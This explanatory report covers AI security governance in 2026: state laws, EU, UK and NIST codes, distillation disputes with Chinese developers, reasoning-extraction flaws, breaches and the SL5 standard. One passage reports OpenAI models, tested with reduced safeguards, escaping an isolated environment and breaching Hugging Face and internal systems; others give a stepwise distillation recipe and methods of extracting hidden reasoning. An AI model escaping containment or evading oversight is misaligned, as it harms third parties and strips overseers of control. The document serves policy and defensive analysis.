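All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights and kept them secret, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident, however dangerous the model, because it would not yet have hurt anyone. A reporting duty would arise if someone later used the stolen model in an attack that injured people, but by then it would be too late to prepare. California's whistleblower rules use a wider definition that also covers theft that damages property.

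Signatories of the EU code promise to report a serious cyber security breach involving the model, including theft of its weights, within five days. The Commission could then learn of a theft in time to warn other developers. A company that operates in both the EU and California might have to report such a breach to the EU but not to California.

State laws also do little to control training data or malicious inputs directly. A developer must describe how it reduces catastrophic risks, which could include filtering or classifiers, but it may choose other methods. The laws do not require developers to audit training data, check it for poisoning or test against prompt injection.

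### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026. It is the only one of the three laws that requires an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A large developer must hire an auditor every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, if that is later.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety and to all the material it reasonably needs, including documents that the public sees only in part. Because those documents could help an attacker, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's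 premises and may forbid copying and note-taking.

The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any important failure and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. For the two-person rule, the auditor could check access records to see whether a second person had approved each export, but would have no legal benchmark for deciding whether the rule was enough to protect that model.

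TechNet, an industry group, raised a similar objection to the audit. Its representative told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, but his reply did not address what they should measure. For security, the objection is strongest when a framework is vague. Without a national standard, an auditor can still check whether staff log in with physical keys, but not whether a developer provides "robust protection".

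OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed the House 110 to 0. Both had already published frameworks, so complying may cost them less than it would cost a company starting from nothing. The Trump administration has strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers. Levi and colleagues describe the three acts as part of an emerging patchwork.

The penalties are small compared with those in the EU. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation is 0.015%. A court could penalise several violations separately, and a company publicly found to have broken its own security rules might lose customers. Still, the Commission's fines give developers a stronger reason not to cut spending on security.

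### The White House accord

The main new federal agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

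The accord's use of an outside auditor goes further than the commitments of July 2023, which had no system for checking whether companies kept them. A signatory could in principle have an audit before the Illinois requirement begins in 2028. But the government cannot sue a company under the accord for hiring a lenient auditor or never hiring one. In Illinois, the attorney general can seek a penalty against a large developer that does not get the required audit.

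### The UK code and the ETSI standard

Technical standards give engineers more detail than these laws do. In January 2025 the UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which builds on the NCSC and CISA's 2023 guidelines. Its 13 principles cover AI systems in general, from design to disposal, so both a company that trains a model and a bank that installs a chatbot can use them.

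An organisation that claims to follow the code must meet the provisions that use "shall" but has more freedom over those that use "should". The code also assigns tasks to different groups, including developers, the operators who run a system, and the people responsible for its data. Without this division, if one company trained a model and another connected it to customer records, each might assume that the other had checked the connection.

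Developers and operators keep track of their model assets, control who can access them, and use separate environments for development. A developer that lets customers query its model through an online interface applies controls, such as query limits, against attacks through that interface. When an organisation retires a system, it securely disposes of the system's data and models.

The UK code requires developers that use public data to document how they obtained the data and where it came from, because they may discover poisoning only after training, if at all. The record should include the web address and the time of collection. The code also calls for checks on data and inputs, and for a security test before release, preferably with help from independent testers.

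In April 2025, ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification based on the UK code, and it later turned the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223. This makes the requirements easier to use outside the UK. The standard is voluntary, but a government department in Spain, for example, could write it into a contract, and the supplier would then have to meet it. EN 304 223 is separate from the standards that European bodies are writing to support the AI Act's high-risk rules.

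### NIST's drafts for AI systems

US federal agencies use SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to protect their computer systems. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to AI. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them.

For example, to apply the catalogue's rule of least privilege to an AI agent, someone has to decide which tools the agent may use and whose permissions it has. An overlay can specify both without requiring a new security system, and an organisation that already uses SP 800-53 can add these specifications to its existing checks.

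NIST proposed overlays for five situations: using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. The two agent overlays are the most relevant to prompt injection, and the developer overlay is the closest to the 2023 lists. NIST began with an outline for predictive AI, such as a model that scores loan applications, so its first detailed work did not address protecting a frontier model's weights.

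NIST's drafts do not bind private developers, but they could become important because agencies can write the controls into contracts and auditors need a standard to measure against. A finished overlay for AI developers would answer part of TechNet's objection to the Illinois audit.

The table compares the laws, codes and drafts by legal force, by what they cover and by who checks.

| Instrument | Force | Weights | Training data | Malicious inputs | Outside check |
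|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | Adequate security for models with systemic risk | Copyright policy and public summary | Adversarial testing and reduction of systemic risks | Commission can request information and evaluate models |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | General cyber security of the system | Quality, bias and origin, with measures against poisoning | Measures against inputs designed to cause failure | Depends on the system, often self-assessment |
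| EU code of practice | Voluntary, accepted as a way to show compliance | Security goal and detailed measures | Checks for tampering, with filtering as an option | Safeguards that resist jailbreaks | External security reviews, with some discretion |
| California SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Publish and follow own practices for unreleased weights | No specific duty | No specific duty | No audit |
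| New York RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Publish and follow own practices for unreleased weights | No specific duty | No specific duty | No audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law from January 2027, with main duties from 2028 | Publish and follow own practices for unreleased weights | No specific duty | No specific duty | Annual independent audit |
| White House accord | Voluntary | General internal controls | General internal controls | General internal controls | External auditor |
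| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires them | Track assets and control access | Record sources and check data | Check inputs and limit queries | Independent testing recommended |
| NIST overlays for AI | Draft guidance | Adapted general security controls | Adapted general security controls | Adapted general security controls, including for agents | None unless a contract requires it |

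## 2026: copying a model's abilities without stealing its weights

The weight protections in the EU code and the American state laws do little to stop a customer from paying for a model's answers and training another model on them. This technique, called distillation, is common and often legitimate. In 2026 it became the subject of a dispute between the American and Chinese governments, after American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of using it on a huge scale through fraudulent accounts.

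### How distillation works

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls the model that produces the training data the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. Suppose a company wants its own model to get better at programming. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a student that can already read and write, either the company's own model or an open-weight one.
2. Write tens of thousands of programming tasks, or have a model write them.
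3. Send the tasks to the teacher through the same paid interface that other customers use, and save the answers.
4. Discard the bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
5. Fine-tune the student on the rest, so that it learns to predict the teacher's answers token by token.

The company can also have the student attempt the tasks itself, ask the teacher to grade the attempts, and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

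In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington showed how cheap distillation can be. According to Windows Central's *Forget DeepSeek*, they trained a model called s1 on 1,000 questions, with answers from one of Google's Gemini models, in less than 30 minutes for under $50. The cost was low partly because they started with Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already trained and published.

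This process doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. The answers are what the developer sells, so it cannot withhold them or have a second employee approve each one. Limiting outgoing data doesn't help much either. If 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens of about four characters each, they would fill 64 gigabytes, or about 2% of what the popular text service in the earlier example sends its users in a day.

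Classifiers for dangerous content may also miss this copying, because each request can be harmless. OpenAI warns that a student model trained on ordinary programming help may learn skills that also work for cyberattacks, without the teacher model's safeguards.

### Which uses break the rules

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. A company may also distil someone else's open-weight model if the licence allows it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defends distillation as an important principle of open-source development, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*

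Whether a customer may train a model on a closed model's answers depends on the developer's terms of use. Google's terms forbid customers from using the Gemini interface to develop competing models, so even a university project like s1 may have broken them. Using a false identity to get around a regional ban is a separate breach, even if the customer never trains a model on the answers.

Breaking a company's terms is not necessarily a crime. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, states that distillation is not illegal. At meetings in July 2026, US officials warned Chinese regulators that some ways of collecting models' output could amount to intellectual property theft. The regulators said they were open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments.

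### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to copy its abilities. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

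| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for reinforcement learning, and censorship-safe answers to political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
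| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These figures come from Anthropic's records. The company says industry partners confirmed some of its findings, but it describes the evidence without publishing the records, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts. The figures also count requests, not how much any model learned from the answers. Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and uses this claim to argue for export controls on chips, which it has consistently supported.

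OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. Google's involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law.

### The US agencies' warning and China's reply

The US government made its own accusation in an April White House memo. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports the memo's warning that copying could also strip out a model's guardrails.

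On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also describe grey-market resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from, and premium subscriptions that companies buy in bulk and share among teams.

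The agencies list the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot copied from but do not say how they established this. DeepSeek's list includes GPT-5 among the models it used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

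They also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek never presented this figure as its total cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that it covered only the final training run and that DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in evidence or law. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies use worldwide and said American developers had used it extensively on Chinese models. The US agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate. The ministry's argument does not address the more specific charge that the companies used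 resellers and disguised accounts to get around access restrictions.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot had denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model through distillation.

### What outsiders have found

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They describe researchers using American models to produce training data and companies building software to automate the work. This is good evidence that the practice is widespread in China, but it does not confirm Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts or show that the government knew about them.

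Researchers at the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and two other organisations looked for traces of copying in the models themselves. They gave open-weight models the first few words of closed models' reasoning on 90 questions. Kimi K3's continuations were often strikingly similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while a DeepSeek model showed no such similarity to the Claude model. The researchers said their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Two models might, for example, resemble each other because their developers trained them on some of the same public text.

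### Controls on accounts

A developer can limit how many requests each account sends, but a copier can open more accounts. Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, so a limit low enough to stop the relaying would also stop most ordinary customers.

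Identity checks make each extra account harder to obtain. Anthropic has tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the three routes it says fraudsters exploited most often. These checks may not help if a reseller pays real people to open accounts or buys existing ones.

Developers therefore also look for accounts that behave as a group. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the signs the agencies recommend watching for, including use around the clock and new subscriptions that reach maximum usage almost immediately. Anthropic noticed accounts with shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for help with data analysis from hundreds of accounts look suspicious, even though any one of them would look normal alone.

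Someone copying a model can spread requests across several AI companies and cloud services so that each sees only part of the campaign. The agencies want these companies to compare what they find, and the Frontier Model Forum already gives developers one place to do so. Each company could then search its own records for network addresses or prompt patterns that another had found.

If a developer suspects copying but isn't sure, the agencies suggest making the model's answers less useful for training by shortening the reasoning, varying the style, or switching the customer to a weaker model without saying so. Once the developer has confirmed malicious copying, it can alter the answers. The agencies warn that copiers already test the quality of what they collect to detect such measures.

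In October, Anthropic said its new measures had cut the data taken in distillation attacks by about 90% to 99%, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. That figure can't include attacks Anthropic didn't detect.

According to the same article, the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. The Information based its report on unnamed people with direct knowledge. If the report is true, OpenAI's controls did not prevent large-scale copying of its newest model. DeepSeek released its model on 17 October, about six weeks after OpenAI released Astra.

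### Hidden reasoning and the October flaw

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasoning traces are especially useful for training a student model because they include abandoned approaches and corrected mistakes, which the final answer leaves out. OpenAI therefore hides the full traces from customers and offers summaries instead.

Hiding the traces has proved difficult. Developers sent customers encrypted copies of the traces, which the customers' software returned with the next request so that the developers did not have to store them. In August 2026 the Tübingen researchers and their colleagues reported that they had recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models using weaker models from the same companies. All three companies changed their systems after the researchers alerted them.

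In July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 attempts by more than 4,000 users to extract reasoning from its models. It linked a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July but did not say how many attempts succeeded.

OpenAI's repairs in August left open another way to expose hidden reasoning. Xint, a company that uses AI to find software flaws, found it in a feature for compressing long conversations. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint published its findings three days later. It argued that the flaw could have allowed copying at scale, but it did not report training a model on the exposed reasoning to test how much it would help.

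The flaw resembles the "confused deputy" problem that David C describes when discussing prompt injection. Customers could not read the encrypted reasoning, but OpenAI's systems could, and a customer could get a model to pass it on. Encryption alone could not prevent this, so a developer has to check every feature that handles the reasoning.

OpenAI later tested its defences internally with automated attacks that tried to recover its models' hidden reasoning. On average, 54.0% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The test does not show how well OpenAI can stop someone from training a model on ordinary answers.

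### Costs to privacy and research

The records used to identify someone copying a model can also reveal a lot about other customers. Anthropic used request metadata to trace accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and it could examine an innocent customer's records in the same way. When companies share indicators, some of this information may reach competitors and government agencies. A person with good reason to stay anonymous, such as a journalist in a country that restricts AI services, may be unable to pass a strict identity check.

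Hidden reasoning also creates a privacy risk, because traces can contain passwords or other secrets from a user's conversation. The Tübingen researchers warned that someone could use their method to retrieve such data, so fixing these flaws protects customers as well as developers.

The control that causes researchers the most trouble is when a developer secretly changes the model's answers. A safety researcher may send a model thousands of similar questions, day and night, from several accounts, and so may someone trying to copy it. If the developer switches the researcher to a weaker model without notice, the results will be wrong and the researcher may publish them. A visible block would do less damage because the researcher could appeal or at least discard the data, but it would also alert someone copying the model, who could then open new accounts.

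Hiding reasoning traces also prevents outside scientists from studying how a model reached its answer. A developer could give approved researchers fuller access under a separate agreement, though it would then decide who gets to study its models.

### Protecting know-how

A competitor may also want the techniques behind a model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights". They include better ways to clean training data, methods for refining a trained model, and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run.

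A recipe for training a model may exist in the code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it. Encrypting the document doesn't stop those people from revealing the recipe at a conference. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Competitors can learn some insights without inside access. Once a company releases a model that reasons before answering, for example, they know the approach works, even if they cannot see its reasoning traces.

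RAND's experts rated 44 methods of attack. They judged those that involve spying through people, or weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures, to be highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The ratings are rough because RAND combined yes-or-no judgments from 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely in their own time, into five grades.

The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, add to the protections for weights. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good business security. ISL3 adds formal classification of sensitive information, separate network areas, checks on suppliers and an insider-threat programme. ISL4 and ISL5 are meant to defend against state attackers and might require government help.

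One control at the lower levels is the need-to-know rule, under which an engineer who works on the chat window would not have access to the notes on a new training method. A criminal who stole that engineer's password could not use it to read the notes. The company has to decide who needs which documents and update those permissions when people change jobs, but most staff can work as before.

At the highest security levels, a company might move sensitive research into an isolated building with shielding that blocks the faint signals computers and screens give off. A well-equipped spy nearby may be able to pick up these signals without it. Staff could not take this work home or discuss it freely with colleagues outside their group. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect such measures to substantially restrict ordinary research, and they leave each company to decide which of its ideas are worth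 protecting this way.

### What the copier gains

| Route | What the copier gets | What the copier still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | The whole model, ready to run | Machines to run it |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities, in a different model | A student model, computing power for training, and access to the teacher |
| Stealing know-how | The means to build better models | Data, computing power and skilled engineers |

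A criminal group with a few powerful machines would gain most from stealing the weights, because it could use the model immediately. Distillation suits a developer that already has a decent model and wants to improve particular skills without breaking into anyone's systems. According to Reuters, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. When the original model's developer releases a better one, the copier has to collect new answers.

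Know-how can keep its value for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way to train models using people's ratings of the models' answers. Someone who stole the method before its inventors published it could have used it on one model after another. Thieves who lack the resources to use an idea can still sell it to a better-equipped developer.

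The routes also overlap, because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model. Some techniques can be used without a huge budget. RAND singles out methods for improving a model after its main training, since a small team could apply them to a free open-weight model.

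## 2026: breaches, and plans to withstand state attackers

### What intruders are known to have taken

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no public, confirmed case of an intruder stealing a model's weights. That still appears to be true of the leading developers. But in October 2026 intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses, and reached some of its customers' models.

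Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October and that investigators attributed it to a well-known criminal group motivated by money. On 24 October, an intruder reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud company that hosted the firm's research machines.

Fireworks first reported no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets. It later revised this, reporting an "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. In Taiwan, *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) described the incomplete models as partial model weights.

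Part of a customer's model may not run, and is worth far less to a thief than a complete copy of a leading model. The case also shows that public accounts of a breach can change. Fireworks published the update on 9 November, a month after it discovered the first breach.

An outsider can also use a private model without obtaining its weights. In 2025 an xAI employee accidentally published an API key on the code-sharing site GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private models, including unreleased versions of Grok and some that appeared to have been trained on SpaceX and Tesla data, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). GitGuardian, which searches public code for leaked keys, warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. Unauthorised people also used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

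A developer can end this kind of access by cancelling a key or closing an account, but it cannot cut off access to stolen weights. Even so, two months would give an intruder plenty of time to collect the model's answers for distillation.

### What the Hugging Face breach changed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had accessed some of the company's internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had altered its public models or datasets. Tampering could have done more damage than copying, because people download models from Hugging Face and run them on their own machines.

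OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the breach happened during one of its own model evaluations. The company had been testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, and the models escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

The 2023 lists of security controls mainly addressed outside attackers and employees. After the breach, OpenAI also had to treat its own models as possible intruders and its test environments as needing strong security. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged in *The Defender’s Window* that the company had underestimated what its models could do to real systems. The company decided to rewrite its safety framework, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

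Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI also wanted California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI published its request on 22 August. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*, developers would have to watch models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past other organisations' security. They would also have to maintain cyber security throughout development, with particular attention to models that try to get around internal controls.

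SB 53 already requires large developers to assess the risk that a model will evade oversight during internal use. OpenAI's change would add an explicit duty to monitor for such evasion. A year earlier, the company had written to California's governor about the costs of fragmented regulation. Diario TI calls the new position a change of emphasis, since the earlier letter did not name SB 53.

### OpenAI's proposals for mandatory security

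In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules covering testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

On 21 October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* set out a more specific plan for cyber security. The company wants governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers of frontier models, companies that host and run models, organisations that offer them to the public, and users. OpenAI considers this urgent because it sees a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use advanced AI to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

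Including hosting companies would fill a gap in the California, New York and Illinois laws, which place security duties on developers. A thief can also steal a model from a company that runs it for someone else. The attack on Fireworks' cloud supplier came two days after OpenAI published its proposals.

OpenAI cites its own failure in support of the proposal, saying that its models compromised parts of its internal research systems as well as Hugging Face's. That makes the proposal more credible, although a company of its size can also meet new security rules more easily than a small competitor can. Congress would still have to define "secure" by saying which attackers a system should withstand. Otherwise, a duty to secure a system would have the same weakness as the 2023 promises.

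### A standard for the top of RAND's scale

Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of their SL5 standard in March 2026. The task force is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it warns that current best practice falls short of this level. It thinks that on the present course, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

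The standard is mainly for a company that is close to automating its research. According to Thiergart and colleagues, a model's economic value will by then come increasingly from the research it does inside the company rather than from serving customers. This makes strict isolation more practical, because a model used only for internal research does not have to respond to millions of outside users over the internet.

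### Why buildings and chips come first

The draft sorts its controls into ten families taken from NIST's catalogue, but this version covers only measures that a company must plan years ahead. A company can change its login rules in a week, but it cannot quickly convert an ordinary data hall into a shielded one, and chip makers need years to develop a new security feature. If a developer waits until it has a model that a state would try its hardest to attack, it will have to protect that model with the buildings it already owns and the chips already on sale.

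The draft's building requirements borrow from ICD 705, the American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. All equipment with network access to protected information must be inside a "Red Zone", an area with continuous walls, floor and ceiling. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must be shielded and unable to open. Nobody may use wireless devices inside. The area also has radio shielding, interlocking entrance doors, and separate power equipment that stops spies from using changes in the current to learn what the computers are doing.

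Thiergart and colleagues leave open how many of the ICD 705 rules a company needs. That depends on whether the company fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage, AI systems that act on their own, and the theft of research ideas. Soundproofing, for example, could keep someone from overhearing a new training method, but it doesn't help protect weights, because nobody can steal terabytes of them by listening through a wall.

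The chip requirements apply confidential computing to AI accelerator chips. An accelerator sits in a host computer, whose software usually has a lot of control over it. Under the draft, only the accelerator would decrypt the weights. It would encrypt its results before the host could access them, and it would block the host's access to its memory regardless of any commands from the host's software.

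An accelerator must also prove its identity and show that it is running authorised software before anyone sends it weights. It uses a key locked inside the hardware to sign a record of how it started up. The sender can check the signature without trusting the host.

Thiergart and colleagues say that current commercial chips fall short. The memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in the host's processor, and commercial chip makers do not claim that their chips resist physical attacks. Current chips also do not prevent "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines permitted, individually harmless operations to do something forbidden. For example, one operation might copy some weights into temporary memory, and another might send out that memory's contents.

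One possible solution is Ascend-CC, a research design that checks the order of the operations. Another is to merge many small operations into larger programs and verify that none of them can leak data, alone or in combination. A developer could take the second approach without waiting for chip makers, but this would complicate its own engineering.

### An enclave for the weights

The draft puts all of a developer's protected work on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" hold the machines that need direct access to the weights to train, run or study a model. Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs in the enclaves, and engineers may not write and run code there interactively. Engineers try out new ideas on the rest of the isolated network, where a model can also write and run its own experiments in confined environments.

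Each enclave has a physical limit on outgoing data, like the one in RAND's SL4. A limit of 1 gigabyte a day, as in the earlier example of a trillion-weight model, would allow about 250 million tokens of text, enough for a great many research notes and programs. The popular public service in that example sends its customers about 3,000 times as much, so the same enclave could not serve the public.

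The limit also hinders training across several sites. If two data centres exchanged a two-byte update for every weight each day, they would send 2,000 gigabytes, or 2,000 times the allowance. The draft therefore restricts each enclave to one building and requires larger transfers to be made on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some reinforcement learning might work with one exchange of drives a day, but they call the idea speculative and accept that distributed training may be impossible under this rule.

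They would like to know whether a fast network link between enclaves could ever be safe enough to use instead. For other connections between sites, they require two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. One of the draft's three main open questions is whether even several such devices would withstand attacks by a leading state.

### Staff and incoming data

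The draft divides staff into five sensitivity levels by what they can access. People at the lowest level undergo basic checks, while those at the two highest also have interviews, and investigators question their references. Only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Staffing one zone around the clock would take 336 staff hours a week, or at least nine full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. A company would need more employees to escort every repair technician.

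Sensitive operations on weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them from the top level. Thiergart and colleagues emphasise this rule because they doubt that private vetting can reliably detect a spy.

An isolated network still needs material from outside, including training data, software and test questions. Under the draft, all of it first goes to a separate staging area, where automated systems check it for poisoned documents, jailbreaks and other attacks, and hold anything suspicious for people to review. The screening covers both training data and the inputs to finished models, which most of the governance texts treat separately.

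If a developer brought in 100 million documents and the system flagged 1% of them, human reviewers would have a million to read. One reviewer reading 1,000 a day would need 1,000 working days. The draft therefore allows a company to review only a sample, as long as the sample is large enough to show whether the detection works.

What the system fails to flag is a more serious problem. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, which fits the results of the adaptive attacks on twelve defences and the experiments with 250 poisoned documents. Their draft requires companies to invest in better detection, but they do not know whether the necessary breakthroughs will happen. Until they do, a company could meet the standard's requirements for incoming data and still train its model on a well-made poisoned document.

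### NIST's draft on AI data centres

On 27 July 2026 NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It examines the computers, networks and storage inside an AI data centre, and leaves the building, its power and cooling, its suppliers and its staff to a separate project. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and the analysis is meant as a basis for guidelines. The public comment period ended on 25 September, according to the draft.

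Guo and Tomlinson start from NIST's existing work on scientific supercomputers and ask what is different about AI. Both kinds of facility have four zones: one for computing, one for storage, one where users and data enter, and one where administrators run the system. The entrance zone is more exposed in an AI data centre because it receives requests from the public, brings in outside data and may pass data to other systems. Guo and Tomlinson place a gateway there to limit requests, filter content and help keep records. They add that some high-security data centres can also limit how fast data moves in and out.

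Hardware in a large AI data centre fails every day and sometimes every hour, so a saboteur's damage could look like a routine breakdown. A single failure can stop a training run that has been going for weeks. Frequent failures would also make SL5 expensive, since each repair inside a Red Zone requires trusted escorts.

Many AI data centres share hardware among several customers. An attacker who breaks out of one customer's section might reach another customer's training data or alter that customer's model. Guo and Tomlinson also doubt that occasional audits are enough, because models and data change too often. They want automatic records that track data from its arrival to its effect on a model's weights.

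| | SL5 standard, version 0.1 | NIST SP 800-239, draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Detailed controls for a few measures that take years to prepare | Analysis of threats, with basic recommendations |
| Attackers | Leading states on their top priorities | A range of threats, with no single class of attacker |
| Buildings and staff | Shielded buildings and five levels of vetting | Left to separate work |
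| Limits on outgoing data | A physical limit around every weight enclave | An option for some high-security sites |
| Status in late 2026 | Voluntary first draft | Draft, with comments closed |

### Can any company stop a determined state?

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. SL5 does not promise to stop those states every time, but it could force them to use one of the handful of top-priority operations they can mount, and so give up another target. Stealing a weakly protected model might take only one of the many routine operations a leading country runs each year.

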